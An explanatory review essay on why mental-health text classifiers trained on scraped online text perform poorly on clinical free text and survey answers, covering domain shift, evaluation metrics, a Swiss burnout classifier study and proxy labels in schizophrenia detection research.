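# Why mental-health text classifiers trained on scraped online data can fail on clinical free text

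## What these classifiers do and what it means to fail on new text

A mental-health text classifier is a program that labels the writer of a text as, for example, depressed or not, at risk of suicide or not, or burnt out or not. Such programs are meant to help detect problems early, since many people with depression seek help late or never. Most published classifiers were trained on scraped data, meaning text from websites, forums and social media that nobody wrote for the study. Hospitals, therapists and occupational-health services hold clinical free text, which is unstructured writing from care or assessment, such as patients' messages, open survey answers, interview transcripts and clinicians' notes. Employees' open answers in wellbeing surveys raise the same problems, so they belong in the same group. A classifier that scores well on scraped text often does much worse on clinical free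 text, partly because of how people build these programs and partly because of how they test them.

### From labelled texts to a yes or no

These classifiers are trained on a collection of labeled texts, usually with only two possible labels. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) covers 75 papers on social media from 2013 to 2018, of which 63 used two classes and 47 classified people rather than single posts. This matters because a forum user may leave years of posts, while a survey respondent leaves a sentence or two.

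The text then has to be converted to numbers. Older methods count words and feed the counts to a standard statistical method such as logistic regression. Newer ones start from a pretrained language model such as BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. Its developers trained it on a very large quantity of ordinary, unlabeled text by hiding words and adjusting the network until it predicted them well. The trained network represents each word in its context, so "down" gets different numbers in "feeling down" and "sit down". Ge, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Large Language Models in Mental Health Disorder Detection*, describe this use of context as the advantage over hand-picked features such as emoticon counts or posting frequency.

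The researchers then fine-tune the pretrained network. They add a small output layer, run the labelled examples through the network, and adjust it a little each time so that its output moves towards the right label. The finished classifier gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. Someone picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the program flags every text that scores above it.

Training a classifier means searching for the function with the lowest average error on the examples. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) explains why this works. If the examples are drawn independently from some distribution, the average error on them approaches the true error on new draws from that distribution as the number of examples grows. This guarantee does not cover text drawn from a different distribution. The training procedure also does not distinguish a symptom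 of depression from any other pattern that lowers the error.

### Why the training text comes from the web

Privacy is one reason researchers train on scraped online data instead of clinical text. Scherbakov, Hubig and colleagues (2025) note in *Natural Language Processing and Social Determinants of Health in Mental Health Research* that many holders of clinical text have strict data-protection policies and keep outside researchers away from it. Good labels are also expensive because they take expert time. Social media offers far more text, and Owen, Lynham and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, describe that volume as a very good technical fit for language-processing methods. A well-known Reddit collection of self-reported depression diagnoses has about 9,000 depressed users and 100,000 controls, while the best-known collection of clinical-style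 interviews, the Wizard of Oz part of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (DAIC), has 189 interviews.

How heavily does the field lean on the web? Zhang, Schoene and colleagues (2022), in *Natural language processing applied to mental illness detection*, went through 399 papers from 2012 to 2021. Social media posts were the data source in 81%, interviews in 7%, electronic health records in 6%, screening surveys in 4% and narrative writing in 2%. (English also accounts for 81% of the datasets in that review. This looks like a copying error but is a coincidence: the source shares add up to 100%.)

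Scherbakov and colleagues' newer and much larger review found a quite different mix of sources. Among its 1,768 studies, about 42% used clinical data, a third used social media, 5% used web forums and just over 1% used surveys. The two reviews cover different research, so this difference doesn't show a move away from the web. Scherbakov and colleagues included every use of language processing in mental-health research, such as programs that extract facts from hospital notes, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted only papers on detecting illness. The newer review also leaves out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on classifiers.

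Social-media studies show little sign of moving toward clinical evidence. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data* (He, He and Liu, 2026) found 136 journal articles since 2021. Of these, 104 used proxy labels, such as forum membership, in place of a diagnosis, and six used clinical or service records.

### Clinical free text and the questionnaires behind it

One kind of clinical free text is the clinician's note, in which a professional writes about the patient in the third person, often in abbreviations, for colleagues who will take over the case. *Natural language processing to extract symptoms of severe mental illness* (Jackson, Patel and colleagues, 2017) used discharge summaries of this kind from a provider serving 1.2 million people in south London. Such notes mention many symptoms the patient does not have ("denies suicidal thoughts"), which is enough to mislead a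 program that counts alarming words. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (2026) covers 101 studies of these notes.

An interview transcript contains the patient's own words, but they are spoken, and every answer depends on the question before it. A message to a therapist or clinic has one known reader, from whom the writer usually wants something, such as advice, an appointment or a change of medication. An open survey answer responds to a fixed prompt, often in a line or two, for a researcher the respondent will never meet. If the survey comes from an employer, the respondent has reason to be careful. All of these differ from long posts written under a pseudonym to strangers with the same illness.

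The differences seem to matter even when no web text is involved. Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, pooled studies that had an independent measure of depression and left out those based only on social media. Average accuracy was 0.84 for structured interviews, 0.79 for messages and chat logs, 0.75 for open-ended questions and 0.70 for exchanges with therapists. The last figure comes from two studies, so it means little on its own. Still, of the study features they tested one at a time, only the source of the text remained a significant predictor of accuracy, explaining about 14% of the variation between studies.

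In this kind of work the label typically comes from a validated questionnaire, meaning one whose scores have been checked against a better or established measure. For depression this is usually the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), whose nine items match the nine diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode. Respondents rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). Totals run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more is the common cut-off for probable depression. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a study in US sleep centres, cites a meta-analysis of about 44,500 people that checked this cut-off against diagnostic interviews. Compared with semi-structured interviews, the PHQ-9 correctly identified 88% of people with depression and 86% of those without. Compared with fully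 structured interviews, it identified only 67% to 75% of people with depression. A classifier that reproduced PHQ-9 labels perfectly would therefore still be wrong about a fair number of people.

The Oldenburg Burnout Inventory is a common instrument for measuring burnout. Respondents use a four-point scale to rate their agreement with sixteen statements about work, half on exhaustion and half on disengagement. Unlike depression, burnout has no standard diagnostic interview, so validation relies on agreement with other burnout scales.

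### Measuring success, and where to measure it

In a hypothetical survey, 1,000 people answer an open question, 100 of them are depressed according to the PHQ-9, and a classifier flags 170 of the answers.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 80 of 170, or 0.47. Recall, which clinicians call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80), or 0.59. Accuracy is 890 of 1,000, or 0.89, which is high but still below the 0.90 that a program would reach by never flagging anybody.

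All of these depend on the threshold, but AUC does not. It is the chance that a random true case gets a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two depressed people score 0.9 and 0.4, and two others score 0.6 and 0.1. The depressed person has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. If every score halved on a new kind of text, the AUC would still be 0.75, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch neither depressed person.

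The source of the test texts matters at least as much as the choice of metric. Internal validation means testing on held-out text from the training source. It is often done by cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into, for example, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate. External validation means testing on text from another source, as in a German burnout study in which a classifier trained on web texts was tested on survey answers. The difference between the internal and external scores is the generalisation gap. Researchers don't always use these terms consistently. Fisher and colleagues count cross-validation as evaluation on an "external sample", although it uses only text from the original source.

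External tests are scarce. Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, reviewed ten studies of depression screening from text or speech, and most had tested only on data from their training source. The model with the highest scores in the review, 0.99 for both AUC and F1, had no external test. Clinical data can also lack variety. More than half of the results that Fisher and colleagues collected (73 of 129) came from one family of interviews, DAIC and its derivatives.

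### What can change between source and target

The setting that supplies the training text is the source domain, and the setting where people will use the classifier is the target domain. Write x for a text and y for its label. Each domain then has a joint distribution P(x,y), which gives the probability of meeting a particular text together with a particular label. Domain shift means that P(x,y) differs between source and target. There are two ways to take the joint distribution apart:

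P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

In the simplest case, only P(x), the mix of texts, changes. Forum posts run to several paragraphs of slang and backstory, while survey answers are short and fairly stiff. If a sentence like "I haven't enjoyed anything for weeks" is equally good evidence of depression in both places, statisticians call this change covariate shift. A classifier that had learned the true relation between text and label for every kind of text would still work. Real classifiers learn that relation well only for kinds of text with plenty of training examples, and a forum offers few examples of two-line survey answers.

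P(y) is the prevalence, the share of people who have the condition. Scraped datasets are often balanced, with half cases and half controls. The classifier in the table has a recall of 80% and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Given 500 depressed and 500 healthy writers, it flags 400 of the depressed writers and 50 of the healthy ones, so its precision is 0.89 and its F1 is 0.84. In the survey, with 100 cases in 1,000 people, its precision was 0.47 and its F1 was 0.59. Both scores were lower because the prevalence was lower, while the classifier's error rates and people's language stayed the same.

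The third piece, P(y|x), is the probability of a label given the text, and a change in it is called concept shift. If a dataset takes its positive cases from a depression forum and its controls from everywhere else, a post about starting antidepressants almost certainly has a positive label. But many people who write to a clinic about antidepressants have recovered and would score below 10 on the PHQ-9, so the correct label for the same text can be different.

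A change in prevalence alone alters P(y|x). Suppose a phrase is nine times as common among depressed writers as among others. If half the writers are depressed, a text with that phrase has a 90% chance of coming from a depressed person. If one in ten is depressed, the chance is 50%. This change is predictable, and anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct for it. Adjusting for prevalence can't fix the antidepressant example, because there the phrase itself has become much weaker evidence.

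The kind of shift determines what can be repaired. For covariate shift, Kouw and Loog describe weighting each source text in proportion to P(x) in the target divided by P(x) in the source. Estimating this ratio requires only unlabelled text from the target. The method can fail badly when the two domains barely overlap, because a handful of source texts then get enormous weights and training in effect ignores the rest. A change in prevalence can be corrected by weighting the two classes in a similar way, if the target proportions are known. For concept shift, Kouw and Loog write that adaptation is "impossible without labeled target data".

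They also give a bound for the general case, on how much worse a source-trained classifier can do in the target than the best classifier for the target would:

extra error ≤ joint error + ½ × divergence + complexity term

The joint error is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier could achieve. Half the divergence is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often a pair disagrees on source texts and how often it disagrees on target texts. The last term grows with the flexibility of the model. If the same words call for different labels in source and target texts, no single classifier does well on both, so the joint error is large and the bound gives no useful guarantee, however much scraped text is added.

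Textbooks describe data shifts one at a time, but in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) judge that clinical data more often than not undergo several shifts together. They add that the statistics alone may not reveal the cause. In their invented example, a sepsis prediction model fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the input data differ and try reweighting, but it barely helps because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient. Similarly, when a forum-trained depression classifier fails on a staff survey, the drop in F1 looks much the same whether the staff write differently, fewer of them are ill, or "depressed" used to mean posting in a certain forum and now means scoring 10 on a questionnaire.

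## A burnout classifier taken from web texts to survey answers

A Swiss study shows a large drop in performance that is hard to explain. Kurpicz-Briki, Merhbene and colleagues (2024), in *Using Natural Language Processing to find Indication for Burnout with Text Classification*, trained a classifier on German web texts about burnout. Its F1 was about 0.85 on held-out web texts, but between 0.13 and 0.23 on survey answers from people who had also filled in a burnout questionnaire. The group also built training sets from a table of burnout symptoms and from the output of a language model. A classifier trained on a mixture of generated sentences and web texts scored between 0.51 and 0.61. Only 17 people answered the survey, so all the survey scores are uncertain.

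Most of the group works at the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH). In BFH's *How artificial intelligence searches texts for signs of burnout* (2024), the project's leader, Mascha Kurpicz-Briki, says she wants to use open answers because they are harder to fake than a tick-box questionnaire, where anyone can tick "rarely" instead of "often". People writing open answers don't know what the program is looking for, but experts need a long time to read what they write. The group's earlier classifier, trained on Reddit posts, found 93% of burnout cases, though the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Show me your posts, and I’ll tell you if you’re burned out* added that this still needed confirming on real cases.

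### The training texts

Sophie Haug collected the web texts for a bachelor's thesis. First-hand accounts of burnout are much scarcer in German than in English, so she gathered them by hand from articles, blogs, interviews and transcripts of YouTube videos. The set also includes some material that did not come from the web, namely interviews with burnout patients from a doctoral thesis on burnout among doctors and passages from a book of 13 testimonials. In total it has 387 burnout texts and 310 control texts, in which people describe their daily life at work and burnout plays no part.

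These 697 texts are cleaner than most scraped data, since a person chose them and some of the writers were patients. But the set is very small, so we can't infer from a poor result how a classifier trained on 50,000 forum posts would do.

The second training set, BurnoutExpressions v1, is a list of phrases. The researchers took 103 words and expressions from a published table of burnout symptoms, preferring those that a patient might write. A native German speaker then added synonyms, colloquial versions and first-person phrases. For "absences", the speaker added "I am not here today", and for "tendency to cry", a German idiom for someone who cries easily, "built near the water". This produced 508 burnout expressions.

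For the control class, the native speaker looked for an opposite to each of the 508. "Emotional exhaustion" became "have emotional power", and "nagging" became "give positive feedback". Some symptoms have no opposite, so the speaker matched gastrointestinal ulcers with "feeling healthy". The opposite of "blunting" was "euphoria", which points to a weakness of the method, because people without burnout are mostly not euphoric. They write about ordinary things, such as an acceptable lunch, and a list of opposites has few phrases like that.

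To make BurnoutExpressions v2, the researchers sent the expressions in batches of 20 to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. They asked for ten German sentences per expression, in the wording of a person in that mental state. The 1,016 expressions should have produced about 10,000 sentences, but the model returned far fewer, some cut off in the middle. Cleaning left 2,026 burnout sentences and 1,895 control sentences. One typical burnout sentence compares the writer to an empty shell.

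The researchers fine-tuned four classifiers, one on each of these three sets and one on the generated sentences and web texts together. The combined set has 4,618 texts, 85% of them generated. All four classifiers started from GermanBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on German. The researchers trained each classifier on a random 80% of its texts and used the other 20% for internal validation.

Random splitting probably makes the internal scores too high, because sentences generated from the same expression, or passages from the same interview, can end up on both sides of the split unless someone keeps them together. Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues don't mention keeping them together.

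### Seventeen people and four questions

The survey ran online from August to November 2023, for adults in German-speaking Switzerland. The researchers emailed their own networks, posted on LinkedIn and X, and advertised on mental-health community sites. Respondents described how they feel when they get up on a normal weekday, at lunch, and before going to bed, and how they experienced the previous weekend. They also completed the Oldenburg Burnout Inventory. Seventeen people finished the survey, and two of their 68 answers were blank, leaving 66 texts.

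These 17 aren't a patient sample, and they aren't a cross-section of employees either, because the researchers had tried hard to reach people with burnout. Some of the recruitment took place on social media and forums, so the respondents may well be more like the people who write web texts than a clinic's patients would be.

There is no agreed score on the inventory at which burnout begins, so the researchers used three cut-offs:

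- The standard cut-off requires an average of at least 2.25 per item on exhaustion and 2.1 on disengagement, on a scale from 1 to 4. *Burnout and Sources of Stress Among Health Care Risk Managers* uses the same pair of values. Four of the 17 people reached it.
- The strict cut-off is meant for more severe burnout. Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues give one pair of values for working people (2.85 and 2.6) and a higher pair for clinical samples (3.13 and 2.72), but don't state which one they applied. Two people reached it.
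- The total-score cut-off is 35 points out of 64, which seven people reached. This is lenient. Under the scheme in *Burnout among Polish paramedics*, risk begins at 40 points and burnout at 48.

Without a standard diagnostic interview, the right cut-off is hard to determine. *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests* describes a Belgian burnout checklist that health professionals fill in, but even for this checklist, two studies used the Oldenburg inventory as the reference standard.

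The three groups of people are nested. Each half has eight items, so the standard cut-off requires at least 18 points for exhaustion and 17 for disengagement, a total of at least 35. The two people above the strict cut-off are therefore among the four above the standard one, and those four are among the seven.

### The scores, and a program that flags everything

The table gives the F1 scores. The internal ones are approximate. The last row is not from the study, and its derivation follows below.

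| Training texts | Internal F1 | Survey, standard cut-off (4 people) | Survey, strict cut-off (2 people) | Survey, total-score cut-off (7 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web texts | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Expression list (v1) | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Generated sentences (v2) | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Web texts and generated sentences | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| *No training: flag every answer* | | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

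Internal validation predicted performance on the survey poorly. The expression list had the worst internal score, but it did better than the web texts on the survey at every cut-off.

Is 0.58 a good score? van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, argue that a score without a baseline is "basically meaningless", and they call it a major warning sign when a trained model does worse than a program that has learned nothing. For F1, the program to beat is one that flags everything. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this as follows. Suppose a program flags c texts at random, a texts are true cases, and p is the share of true cases among all texts. On average c × p of the flags will be hits. Since F1 is twice the hits divided by the sum of flags and true cases,

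expected F1 = 2cp / (c + a)

This grows with c, so a program that guesses at random gets its highest F1 by flagging every text. Its precision is then p, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

If both blank answers came from people below all three cut-offs, 16 of the 66 answers (24%) count as burnout at the standard cut-off, 8 (12%) at the strict cut-off and 28 (42%) at the total-score cut-off. A classifier that flags every answer would then have F1 scores of 0.39, 0.22 and 0.60, respectively. If both blanks came from the people with the highest burnout scores, these F1 scores drop slightly, to 0.35, 0.17 and 0.57.

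Either way, the web-text classifier is below the baseline at all three cut-offs. The combined classifier is above it at the standard and strict cut-offs but below it at the total-score cut-off. The generated sentences alone beat the baseline only at the strict cut-off, which is also the only one where the expression list alone clearly beats it. Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues overstate these results when they write in their abstract that the curated data yielded models that "perform well in real-world applications".

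The web-text classifier's internal score also looks less impressive next to a baseline that flags every text as burnout. Burnout texts make up 56% of the web set, so this baseline would score 0.71.

### Working back to the flags

All of this assumes that F1 was calculated for the burnout class, but Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues don't say whether it was. The choice of class matters because, as Lipton and colleagues point out, F1 can change completely when the positive and negative classes are swapped.

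The published scores offer a way to check. A classifier flags the same answers whichever cut-off defines the truth, so its three survey scores share one unknown number of flags. The hits have to be whole numbers too. With 16, 8 and 28 burnout answers, exactly one set of whole numbers reproduces the three scores of each classifier to two decimals. For the web-text classifier it is 7 flags, with 2, 1 and 4 hits:

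- standard cut-off: 2 × 2 / (7 + 16) = 0.17
- strict cut-off: 2 × 1 / (7 + 8) = 0.13
- total-score cut-off: 2 × 4 / (7 + 28) = 0.23

The other nine scores fit just as well, which would be unlikely if F1 meant something else. The counts below are a reconstruction, not published data. If one of the blank answers came from one of the two people with the most severe burnout, the counts would change slightly, with one more false alarm for each classifier.

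| Training texts | Flagged, of 66 answers | 2 people above the strict cut-off (8 answers) | 2 more above the standard cut-off (8 answers) | 3 more above the total-score cut-off (12 answers) | 10 people below all cut-offs (38 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web texts | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Expression list (v1) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Generated sentences (v2) | 26 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Web texts and generated sentences | 15 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

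The web-text classifier failed mainly by flagging too few answers. It flagged seven, which included only 2 of the 16 burnout answers at the standard cut-off. Its F1 scores at the three cut-offs were 0.17, 0.13 and 0.23, about as good as the averages of 0.15, 0.11 and 0.17 expected from seven random flags, and far below the baseline of flagging every answer. A lower classification threshold might have helped. The researchers report only F1 for the survey, not AUC, which would measure how well the classifier ranked burnout answers above the others.

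The lower share of burnout in the survey explains only a little of the drop. Suppose the classifier had precision and recall of 0.85 on web texts. If its error rates had stayed the same on the survey answers, its F1 at the standard cut-off would have been about 0.70.

The control class is a more likely cause. The control texts in the web set are about ordinary working days, while the burnout texts mostly describe a past crisis. The survey asks everybody about an ordinary day, so an answer about getting up on a weekday may resemble the control texts even if the writer has burnout. Nobody has tested this explanation. The researchers examined which words drove the predictions, but only for the combined classifier.

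The same guess would explain why adding web texts to the training data helped. The classifier trained on generated sentences alone flagged 14 answers from the ten people below every cut-off, but only 4 when web texts were added. Perhaps the web texts supplied the ordinary, healthy prose that a list of opposites lacks.

Seven of the combined classifier's nine hits at the standard cut-off were answers by the two respondents with the most severe burnout. It flagged all four answers from one of them. If that person had written in a flatter tone and the classifier had missed all four, its F1 at the strict cut-off would have been 0.32 instead of 0.61. One person's answers share a vocabulary, a mood and a willingness to complain, so they aren't independent tests, and the 66 answers contain much less information than answers from 66 people would.

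### One label for four answers

Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues labeled every answer with its writer's inventory result, but the classifier's input is a single answer. If someone with severe burnout described a lovely weekend, the answer would be labeled "burnout", and a classifier that correctly classified the text as showing no burnout would be marked wrong.

This limits the scores. Suppose the four people above the standard cut-off all wrote cheerfully about their weekends and gave clear signs of burnout in the other 12 answers. A perfect reader would then have a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. The real limit could be much lower. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, defines burnout as a result of chronic workplace stress, but none of the four questions asks about work, so a respondent can answer them all in full without mentioning a job.

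One remedy is to label each text by what it expresses, so that the labels fit the texts. *Using large language models to assess burnout* does this for 1,944 survey comments by 1,501 nurses, sorting each comment by the dimension of burnout it shows, such as emotional exhaustion. A good score then means that the program classifies comments as an annotator would, which doesn't establish whether the nurse has burnout. The alternative is to combine each person's answers into one prediction and compare it with the questionnaire result, but in the Bern survey this would have left 17 data points.

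### The experts' view

The researchers also showed some of the combined classifier's predictions to a focus group of clinical and scientific experts from their own networks. They report four examples.

All the experts agreed that an answer about a relaxing weekend that "recharged my energy" showed no burnout, although some noted that it described only a moment. For an answer about being completely exhausted and finding each day a struggle, 80% agreed with the burnout label. The doubt was whether the writer might be depressed instead, since burnout and depression overlap heavily. No expert accepted the burnout label on an answer about feeling lonely while a partner was away. The questionnaire results were consistent with their judgment, as the writer scored below every cut-off.

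In the remaining example, the writer is often exhausted by the end of the day, is more or less satisfied, and thinks about how to find more meaning in life. The classifier didn't flag the answer, and all the experts agreed, because nothing in it linked the exhaustion to work. But the writer scored above two of the three burnout cut-offs, so the answer counts as a miss in the F1 scores for those cut-offs.

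Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues conclude that agreement with the classifier was high. Four examples, one of them unanimously rejected, can't support that conclusion, and the researchers don't report how they picked the examples or how many experts took part. The objections are more informative than the percentages. Burnout develops over a long time, and a single answer reflects only one moment. Asking people to look back over a longer period doesn't fully solve this, because they tend to remember anxiety and low mood as worse than they rated them day to day. The researchers therefore recommend collecting text from the same person several times.

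### Did the symptom phrases make the difference?

The four classifiers differ in more than the source of their training texts, so the better results from symptom phrases than from scraped text may have other causes.

One difference is that the web-text classifier got much less training than the combined classifier. The researchers processed 16 texts per update and set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to climb over the first 500 updates. On a single processor, three passes through the web texts take about 105 updates, so the web-text classifier would have finished training with the learning rate at a fifth of its intended peak. The combined classifier got about 690 updates and reached the peak. The web-text classifier still learned to sort web texts.

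A bigger worry is that, before fine-tuning, the researchers added to GermanBERT's vocabulary any words from the expression list that it lacked. BERT normally splits an unfamiliar word into familiar pieces, which carry some of its meaning. A newly added word usually starts as random numbers instead, and acquires a meaning only if the training texts contain it. Classifiers trained on the list, or on sentences generated from it, were trained on those words many times. But some of them, all symptom words, may not have appeared in the web texts at all. If so, the design put the web-text classifier at a disadvantage that an ordinary web-trained classifier wouldn't have. Retraining it with the original vocabulary would show how much this mattered.

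Chance also affects the results, because fine-tuning involves randomness and two runs on the same data can produce different classifiers. Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics varied considerably, but give one score per classifier and cut-off, without a range.

The study is good evidence that a classifier can score high on web texts and still perform near chance on survey answers, even when the web texts are hand-picked and in the same language. It is too small to show how big the gap usually is, since at most seven people counted as burnt out. It also doesn't show whether the combined classifier did better because of the symptom phrases, the larger training set, the longer training or the two respondents who wrote most plainly about their exhaustion.

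### What came next

BFH's repository still lists the study by Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues as a working paper, with no journal version. The group is now collecting the data it lacked through BFH's *MentalWords* project, which runs from September 2025 to August 2029 with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation. According to SocietyByte's *Project MentalWords* (2025), the team is working with a private clinic in Meiringen and the University of Bern, and will compare the language of patients with burnout, depression and anxiety with that of healthy people.

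That design includes the comparison between burnout and depression that troubled the focus group. The team also wants to collect text in a way that fits into a clinic's routine and takes little effort from staff. Some patients find it hard to express themselves in writing, and the project plans to work with transcribed data.

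## How scraped datasets get their labels and comparison groups

In the Swiss survey, the labels came from a burnout questionnaire. Scraped datasets rarely include anything like it, because the people who wrote the posts never filled in a form for the researchers. Researchers instead use a proxy label, which means they treat something visible online, such as membership of a depression forum, as if it were a diagnosis. They also need a comparison group, which they usually take from other forums or from random users of the same site. The choice of proxy label and the choice of comparison group both affect what a classifier learns.

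### Whom each proxy includes and misses

The easiest proxy to collect is whether someone follows a particular account. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) used an earlier study's method, counting every Twitter follower of a schizophrenia support organisation as a person with schizophrenia. But the organisation also serves caregivers, and clinicians and charities are likely to follow it too. The proxy also misses patients who don't use Twitter or don't want to follow a schizophrenia charity publicly.

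Posting in a depression forum takes more effort than following an account, so a depression group drawn from forum posters probably includes fewer professionals. It still includes partners and parents asking for advice, and people who are unhappy but not ill. It also leaves out people with depression who post only about other subjects, such as football.

The most common proxy is a self-reported diagnosis. Researchers search for sentences such as "I was diagnosed with depression", and the more careful ones read the matches to remove jokes and quotations. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) describes a strict version from the 2017 eRisk competition, where programs had to detect depression as early as possible from a person's posts, supplied in instalments. The organisers accepted "In 2013, I was diagnosed with depression" but rejected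 "I have depression", which excludes many people who have diagnosed themselves.

Even an honest self-report is a rough measure. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, cite studies in which people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agreed only modestly with diagnostic interviews. A bigger problem is that self-reports miss people who don't have a diagnosis yet, for whom screening is most useful. If they post on the same site, they may end up in the comparison group.

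Some teams ask clinicians to check the self-reports. Two psychiatrists on Ernala and colleagues' team reviewed 635 Twitter users who had reported a schizophrenia diagnosis, reading each report along with the ten posts before it and the ten after. They judged 153 of the reports (24%) genuine and rated the rest "noisy" or "maybe". This removes many people without the illness, but the psychiatrists had no medical records and could judge only whether an account was convincing. They looked for cues such as mentions of medication and symptoms, so they were more likely to accept people who write openly about being ill.

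### Proxy-trained models on diagnosed patients

Ernala and colleagues then tested these proxies by building one model from 861 followers, one from 412 people with self-reported diagnoses, and one from the 153 people whose reports the psychiatrists had accepted. The controls were random Twitter users who hadn't mentioned schizophrenia, matched to each group on language and numbers of posts, followers and accounts followed.

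The team trained a fourth model on patients' posts. Psychiatric departments had recruited 88 people aged 15 to 35 with schizophrenia or a related psychotic disorder, and had confirmed the diagnosis with a structured interview. Another 55 volunteers had screened negative for psychiatric disorders. All participants provided an archive of their own Facebook or Twitter posts.

All four models used the 500 most frequent words and short phrases as input, plus about 50 scores, mostly from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words in categories such as anger or the body. The researchers set aside 20 patients and 9 healthy controls, trained the patient model on the other 114 people, and tested all four models on those 29 people. The numbers of people flagged in the table are calculated from the published error rates, and the last row is added for comparison.

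| Model trained on | Internal AUC | AUC on the 29 people | F1 on the 29 people | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy controls flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-reports | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 12 | 7 |
| Self-reports checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 15 | 8 |
| Patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| *No training: flag everyone* | | 0.50 | 0.82 | 20 | 9 |

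The patient model did best on the patients and the follower model did worst, even though the follower model had the most training data and the best internal score and the patient model had the least data and the lowest score.

F1 is misleading here because 20 of the 29 people are patients. Flagging everyone would give an F1 of 0.82, higher than even the patient model's. Among the proxy models, F1 mostly rises with the number of people flagged (7, 19 and 23). The model built on checked reports scored 0.70 even though it flagged eight of the nine healthy controls.

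AUC doesn't rise simply because a model flags more people, so it is the better guide, but the test set has only 29 people, who form 180 patient-control pairs. With so few, random scores would give an AUC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of such tests. The self-report and checked-report models both fall inside that range. Ernala and colleagues conclude that clinical checking makes self-reports a better label, which may well be true, but a difference between 0.38 and 0.51 on this test set is weak evidence for it.

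The follower model's AUC of 0.20 is below the range. The model usually gave healthy people higher scores than patients. Reversing its output would give an AUC of 0.80, nearly as high as the patient model's.

### What the proxy models had learned

Ernala and colleagues' analysis of the weight each model gave to each word helps explain how a model can get its predictions backwards. In the follower model, the words that counted most towards schizophrenia included "mental health", "help", "illness" and "thanks", while "I'm" and swear words counted towards the control group. These weights seem to describe charities and professionals, who thank people, post about awareness and seldom swear. One patient who swore a lot was therefore classified as healthy, and one healthy person was classified as ill after joking about using a phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill".

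The model trained on checked reports gave high weights to "cry", "alone", "die" and "sorry", which are more closely related to illness. It flagged a healthy person who used words like "creepy" and "hell" in casual talk and when discussing pop culture, and it missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

Ernala and colleagues conclude that the proxy models had learned how people write when they disclose schizophrenia and look for support on Twitter. The patients rarely did either on social media. Most of them had private accounts, while the people in the proxy datasets posted mostly in public.

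Words about the body and present-tense verbs counted towards schizophrenia in the checked-report model but against it in the patient model. If these reversals are real, they are concept shift. But the patient model's weights are too small and odd to tell us much about schizophrenia. Its top words include "attack", "pray", "burning" and "angel", and with 114 people in training, some of these are probably there by chance.

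### Was it the labels or the platform?

The proxy datasets came entirely from Twitter, while 99% of the posts in the patient study came from Facebook. Part of the drop could therefore be due to the change in platform. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze found that depression classifiers performed substantially worse when moved between platforms.

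Ernala and colleagues anticipated this objection. They compared the Facebook and Twitter texts using word vectors, lists of numbers that reflect how people use each word, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for controls, which they took as proof that the platforms were equivalent. But a similar measure gave 0.91 between the follower dataset and the patient dataset, where the model failed worst, and 0.98 for both kinds of self-report. A classifier can therefore do no better than guessing on a dataset whose similarity to its training data is 0.98, so a high similarity doesn't establish that Facebook and Twitter are interchangeable.

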